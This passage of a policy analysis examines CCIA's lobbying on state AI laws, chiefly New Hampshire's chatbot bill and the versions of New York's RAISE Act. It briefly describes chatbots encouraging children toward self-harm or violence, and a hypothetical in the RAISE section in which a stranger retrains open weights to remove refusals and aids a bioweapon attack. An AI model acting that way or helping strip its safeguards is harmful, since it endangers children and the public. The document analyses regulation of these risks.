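This fits the examples in CCIA's 2023 guide, in which the developer at fault meant to discriminate. But the resemblance is not evidence that CCIA influenced the law. CCIA does not appear to have taken a public position on HB 1709 or HB 149, and statements by TechNet or NetChoice cannot be treated as CCIA's own.

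### The New Hampshire chatbot bill

CCIA more plausibly changed a bill in New Hampshire. That bill dealt with chatbots that encourage children to do dangerous things, not with automated decisions, but CCIA again objected to loose definitions and private lawsuits.

The New Hampshire Senate passed SB 263 in March 2025. The Senate's version would have made a chatbot's operator liable for communications intended to get a child to engage imminently in sexually explicit conduct, illegal drug use, self-harm, suicide or violence (New Hampshire General Court, *SB 263*, 2025). The child, a parent or a "next friend" could have sued for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees.

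In a letter on 9 April, CCIA (2025) opposed the bill. It said that companies unable to tell what the law prohibited would bar minors, which would restrict teenagers' First Amendment right to information. It also warned that organizations or "unrelated trolls" could sue as a child's next friend even when the parents were involved. CCIA had a point about clarity, because the bill depended on the intent behind a message, and it's not obvious whose intent that is when software writes it. CCIA was less convincing when it compared worries about chatbots and teenagers' mental health to a "moral panic". It relied on a study of digital technology in general, and acknowledged that no such study had examined chatbots directly.

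Two weeks later a House committee voted 17 to 1 for the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2025-1717h to SB263* (2025). It gave the attorney general the sole right to sue and gave companies 90 days to fix violations. It also made operators liable only if they knew, when directing the message to the child, that it was meant to encourage the harmful act. This last change may matter most, because operators seldom know about an individual message before their software sends it, so the attorney general might rarely be able to prove a case.

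CCIA (2025) said in a press release on 23 May that it would testify that day in support of the House amendments to New Hampshire's SB 263, though it still had concerns about the bill's scope. The House passed the bill with an unrelated provision on ending tenancies, and the Senate refused to accept the House version on 12 June, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *SB263-FN* (2025).

The chatbot text survived in another bill, HB 143, which had dealt with no-trespass orders on school and municipal property. On 18 June negotiators from the two chambers replaced the bill's contents with the amended chatbot provisions, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2025-2843CofC to HB143* (2025). Governor Kelly Ayotte signed the bill on 1 August.

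CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) incorrectly states that the original draft of HB 143 included a private right of action. CCIA had opposed that provision in SB 263, and legislators removed it before moving the text to HB 143. The confusion is understandable because the enacted law still has "private right of action" in its title. The Law360 article also reports that individuals can sue under the law. But the New Hampshire General Court's *HB 143* (2025) gives the attorney general "the sole right of action" and allows the attorney general to recover damages for harm to a child.

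It is harder to say how much credit CCIA deserves. Soon after receiving CCIA's letter, the committee made changes that CCIA had asked for. But FastDemocracy's *SB 263* (2025) lists three other people who submitted written opposition, and NetChoice also testified against the private right of action. In a November press release, CCIA (2025) itself attributed the improvements to recommendations by "stakeholders".

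### The patchwork argument

In Rhode Island and Virginia, CCIA also objected that the bills would add to a patchwork of state laws. CCIA (2024) likewise warned that inconsistent rules would confuse companies and discourage new competitors when it opposed three New Jersey bills on hiring tools. It made the same argument when it released its 2026 landscape report on 1 December 2026. Jones wrote in the announcement that companies working across state lines face "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards", which can raise costs and make it harder to develop new technology.

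Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts more than 100 new laws by 1 July. These totals don't measure the burden on any one company. A firm that sells hiring software can ignore a law on children's chatbots, but it has a problem when two states regulate hiring software differently, as Colorado and Texas now do.

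In 2024, CCIA suggested that Rhode Island wait for the policy process under President Biden's executive order on AI to finish. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress then twice failed to override state AI laws (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). A state that followed CCIA's advice would have had neither its own AI law nor a federal one.

States could also reduce the patchwork by copying each other's laws or accepting compliance documents prepared for another state. H 7786 would have let companies reuse an assessment made for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope. CCIA did not mention this provision in its letter on the bill, although it asked Colorado for something similar in 2026. CCIA also wants state laws to be both "targeted" and consistent, but these goals can conflict. Engine found that in 2026 broad frameworks lost ground to narrower rules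 for particular products, yet it still considered inconsistency the central problem for startups.

Consumer groups worry more that companies will escape a law than that they will have to obey several. CCIA's proposed changes to HB 1255, a Maryland bill on hiring tools, show how a company could escape one. CCIA (2024) complained that the bill would cover even a simple filter that screens out applicants without a required degree. It suggested limiting one definition to AI "specifically intended to autonomously make consequential decisions" and excluding anything "purely accessory" to a decision. A company selling software that ranks applicants could then argue that the law did not apply because the ranking was only advice to recruiters, even if recruiters nearly always followed it. CCIA took a less restrictive position in its 2026 Colorado comments, where it accepted that some rankings count.

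Both business and consumer groups opposed Virginia's HB 2094. Three days before the U.S. Chamber asked for a veto, consumer privacy groups told senators, in a letter published by EPIC (2025), that they supported the bill's goal but opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They said it would leave Virginians without meaningful protections. The bill protected "consumers", a term that excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", according to ETO's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)*. An applicant whom the hospital chain rejected might therefore have had no rights under the bill. Covering job applicants would have addressed one of the consumer groups' likely complaints but added to the costs that worried the Chamber. Congress would also have to decide whether to cover them if it wrote the single national law that CCIA wants.

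## New York: the RAISE Act and liability for what others do with a model

Most of the bills described so far dealt with software sold or used for a particular kind of decision. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applied to companies that train frontier models, which other people can use in ways the developer never planned. CCIA mainly objected that the bill would make developers liable for what those people did. Whether it would have done so depends partly on the version of the bill. Legislators rewrote it in June 2025, six days after CCIA's main letter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the rewritten bill that December, and a new text replaced it in March 2026.

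### The bill as introduced

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 as A 6453 and S 6953. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced, covered "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting with little human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

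Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and could not have released a model that created such a risk. Other provisions would have required yearly outside audits, required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and protected employees who raised concerns.

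### The coalition letter of May 2025

CCIA and eight others, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, signed *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter of 12 May that the R Street Institute published. The signatories argued that audits and paperwork before release would slow AI development and shut out new companies, that New York would in effect regulate developers nationwide, and that nobody had shown the bill would make AI safer. They also said developers would be responsible for misuse by third parties, even in applications that others had built on the model. They compared this to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road.

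Some of these complaints don't match the bill's text. It had no approval step, although the signatories said it might require approval before a release. The fines they said were tied to "personnel headcount" were up to $10,000 for each employee whom a developer had retaliated against. Their worry about startups applied only to those that had spent $100 million on training. They were right that the other fines depended on computing costs. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 5% of what the developer had spent on training its frontier models, and later ones up to 15%. Two developers that committed the same violation could therefore have faced very different maximum fines.

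### CCIA's letter of 3 June

CCIA (2025) wrote to the Assembly's leaders in its own name on 3 June, asking them to hold the bill without a vote. Kyle Sepe, its state policy manager for the Northeast, repeated the coalition's concerns, so in this case CCIA's signature on the joint letter is good evidence of its views. He also added two arguments.

The first argument starts from the claim that developers cannot predict what third parties will do with a general-purpose model. Developers also have little control over an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it without dealing with them. Sepe assumed that people should not be liable for what they can neither foresee nor control. He said that the bill subjected developers to a "requirement that they be held liable for the actions of third parties", and concluded that this would significantly reduce the development and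 use of frontier models in New York. He compared a developer to an engine maker, saying that if a mechanic modifies a car's engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine maker.

The second argument is about contracts. Companies usually agree in advance who will be liable for unexpected uses. The bill would have voided terms that shifted liability to users as a condition of access. Sepe wrote that a company selling access to a closed model can at least negotiate with each large customer, but an open-weight developer has only its standard license. Such licenses typically release the developer from liability, a practice he traced back at least to the first GNU General Public License, a widely used free software license. He said open-source developers "cannot function" without these clauses.

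The Assembly had amended the bill once by then, on 16 May, according to Open States' *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's summary of the amended bill, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* (2025), still lists a ban on contractual waivers of liability, so CCIA was probably right that the pending bill contained one.

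### Testing the arguments on one case

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a frontier model. A stranger downloads them, trains the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and uses it to help make a biological weapon that injures 120 people.

Under the bill as introduced, these injuries could count as critical harm resulting from the company's activities if the company had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the stranger to cause them, even if it could not have foreseen what he would do. CCIA had good reason to dislike this test, since a capable model makes many things easier.

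But the bill did not contain the requirement that CCIA described. The company would not have been liable simply because the stranger caused critical harm. The attorney general could sue only "for a violation of this article", and the violations were things the company itself did or failed to do, such as releasing the model without appropriate safeguards. The attorney general should have lost if the company had tested whether people could modify the model in this way and had reasonable grounds to think the risk was low. Skipping the tests would have broken the law even if the stranger had caused no harm.

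CCIA could have made the narrower argument that, after 120 people have been hurt, a court may find it hard to believe the risk looked reasonable beforehand. The introduced bill also neither gave victims a right to sue under it nor ruled one out, and a clause on corporate structures mentioned "damages" that no other provision offered. Separately, victims could have brought an ordinary negligence claim and might have cited a breach of the RAISE Act as evidence of carelessness.

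The mechanic comparison works if nobody could have expected the modification. But people often retrain open-weight models to remove their refusals, and the bill required developers to test whether their models could be "misused, modified" or combined with other software. A closer comparison is an engine maker that knows mechanics often make a certain change and sells the engine without checking whether that change makes it explode. The mechanic would still be at fault, but the maker might be too. CCIA wrote as though only one party could be liable, but courts often divide liability, and Colorado's 2026 law requires them to do so in discrimination cases.

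The contract argument is weaker in this case. The bill as introduced would have voided only terms that waived or shifted "a liability arising from a violation of this article". A license could still have disclaimed responsibility for ordinary bugs, or made users responsible for their own crimes. The license also would not bind the 120 victims or the attorney general, who never agreed to it. The company could ask the stranger to reimburse its fine, but he probably couldn't pay.

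The ban would have mattered more if a bank or hospital chain had agreed to cover a developer's fines in return for access. CCIA says developers of closed models can negotiate individual terms with large customers like these, so it is not obvious that the ban would have hurt open-weight models most. It also would not have reached most open-source developers, since few had spent $100 million on training.

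### The version that passed

The sponsors published a new version on 9 June, and both houses passed it on 12 June. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to party totals in Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's June text of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) no longer contained the ban on shifting liability by contract, the audits, or the protections for employees.

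The new version made it much harder to hold a developer responsible for harm that someone else caused. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The other person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and it had to be something that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. The bill also stated that it created no private right of action and that a developer could argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

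| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed in June and signed in December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million in training compute | Over $100 million in training compute | Frontier developers, with most duties for those over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| When a third party's harm counts | Developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Substantial factor, foreseeable and preventable | Model materially contributed to a foreseeable catastrophe |
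| Contract terms shifting liability for violations | Void | No provision | No provision |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Not mentioned | No right created | No right created |
| Maximum fines | 5% of compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines in the June version of the bill no longer rose with computing costs. The new maximums were lower than the old ones for a developer that had spent more than $200 million on training, and higher for one that had spent less.

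In the stranger's case, the attorney general would now have had to prove more to attribute the injuries to the company. The company would probably have conceded that someone was likely to remove the model's refusals, but it could have denied that a biological attack was a *probable* consequence of publishing the model. The two sides would also have argued about what the company could have done to prevent the attack. A company cannot recall or monitor weights after people download them, so it can act only before publication, for example by removing dangerous biology from the training data. The attorney general might even have argued that the company should have kept the weights private.

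This last possibility gives CCIA its best argument about open-weight models. In its letter, the group urged legislators not to favor closed models over open ones, and a company can more easily meet a duty to prevent misuse if it can monitor its users and cut them off. But if publishing a particular model's weights makes mass casualties more likely, the state has a reason to treat that release differently.

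### CCIA's veto request and press release

On 13 June, the day after the vote, CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. In a press release on 17 June, CCIA (2025) said that the bill "would ban standard safeguards that protect responsible, open AI research" and eliminate the legal protections that developers use to manage the risk of misuse. This was wrong, because the ban on shifting liability had been removed from the bill eight days earlier.

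CCIA also said that developers would be responsible for uses they could not control, and that the bill would expose them to lawsuits "for things they did not cause or intend". Developers could have violated the bill without intending any harm. But only the attorney general could sue under it, and critical harm from someone else's act was attributed to the developer only if the developer had been a substantial factor in it and could reasonably have done something about it. CCIA's description fits the bill as introduced better than the bill on Hochul's desk, but it was exaggerated even for the earlier version.

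Other opponents did address the amended wording. NetChoice also asked for a veto on 17 June. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger (2025), argued in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* that new standards such as "reasonably foreseeable" misuse were dangerously ambiguous for a technology with almost unlimited uses. A week earlier, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source AI developers, had objected that the bill relied on "untested concepts" of what a developer could foresee and prevent. It predicted that the bill would effectively ban the release of large open-source models in New York.

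These objections are more serious than CCIA's. Courts have long judged what was reasonably foreseeable, but they have little experience doing so for a model that thousands of people can alter. A cautious company might keep a fairly safe model private because it couldn't tell how a court would rule. But the bill concerned only misuse on the scale of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so developers didn't have to foresee every misuse.

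### The supporters' reply

Supporters thought the bill asked only for basic precautions. When it passed the Senate, Gounardes (2025) asked in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. His comparison answers the coalition's better than it may seem to, because carmakers have to fit seatbelts even though they aren't responsible for every accident and other people's driving causes most crashes.

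Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who strongly supported the bill, read it clause by clause and concluded that it was mainly about transparency. He thought a developer whose model met all the conditions for critical harm had made a serious mistake. He said the bill would not affect New York's startups and that most of the affected labs already did much of what it required. He considered it insufficient on its own because it avoided substantial costs, left companies as much flexibility as possible and applied to only a handful of them. He also noted that the fines would not grow with the damage, even if an incident cost billions.

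In December a group of New York parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025). They called it a "basic duty of care" like those in other industries. That fairly describes the duty to use appropriate safeguards, and it explains why supporters didn't see the bill as punishing developers for what others do. But the parents exaggerated when they said the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that encourages children to harm themselves, because it covered only harm on a far larger scale.

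### Signature, and CCIA's comments in January 2026

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the wording of California's SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Hochul signed the June version of the New York bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

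CCIA (2026) sent comments to a Senate committee hearing on 15 January, nine days after the amending bill was introduced. Sepe asked legislators to improve the "recently enacted RAISE Act" before they considered more AI laws. He repeated both arguments from his June letter, in places word for word, including the mechanic example and the objection to "the provision that states that entities cannot shift liability to users". Legislators had removed that provision seven months earlier, and neither the law that Hochul signed nor the amending bill contained it.

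Sepe also criticized S 1169, a separate bill on high-risk AI systems that would require outside audits and let people opt out. He warned that it could make developers liable for algorithmic discrimination even when third parties were responsible. In August 2026 CCIA (2026) asked Hochul to veto another bill, A 3411, which would require warnings on generative AI systems, arguing that it lacked clear definitions.

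### The law from January 2027

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced the act's entire text and take effect on 1 January 2027. Most duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

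All frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The company in the example would probably have to report the stranger's attack, because the law now covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people. It would be fined only for its own failures, such as not reporting the attack, making a misleading statement about the risk, or not following its framework. The law no longer bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so a company could release one after weak precautions and avoid a fine if its framework covered the required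 topics and it followed that framework. The victims would have to rely on existing law.

Most of CCIA's objections no longer applied by then. The June version removed the contract ban and the audits, stopped tying fines to computing costs and added the foreseeability test. The 2026 amendments removed the broad duty to prevent unreasonable risk, the provision that came closest to making developers liable for a stranger's misuse. They also brought the act close to California's law, which reduces the patchwork of state laws. Tech:NYC (2025), another industry group, had welcomed that alignment when Hochul signed the bill.

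It is unclear how much CCIA influenced any of this. The contract ban disappeared six days after its letter, but many other groups were lobbying against the bill, and CCIA was still objecting to the ban the following January. Hochul's stated concern was a lack of specificity.

Two of the coalition's complaints still apply at least in part. The law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. The signatories had also asked why the state would exempt Empire AI, its university research project, if these models were so dangerous, and the amended law exempts it by name.
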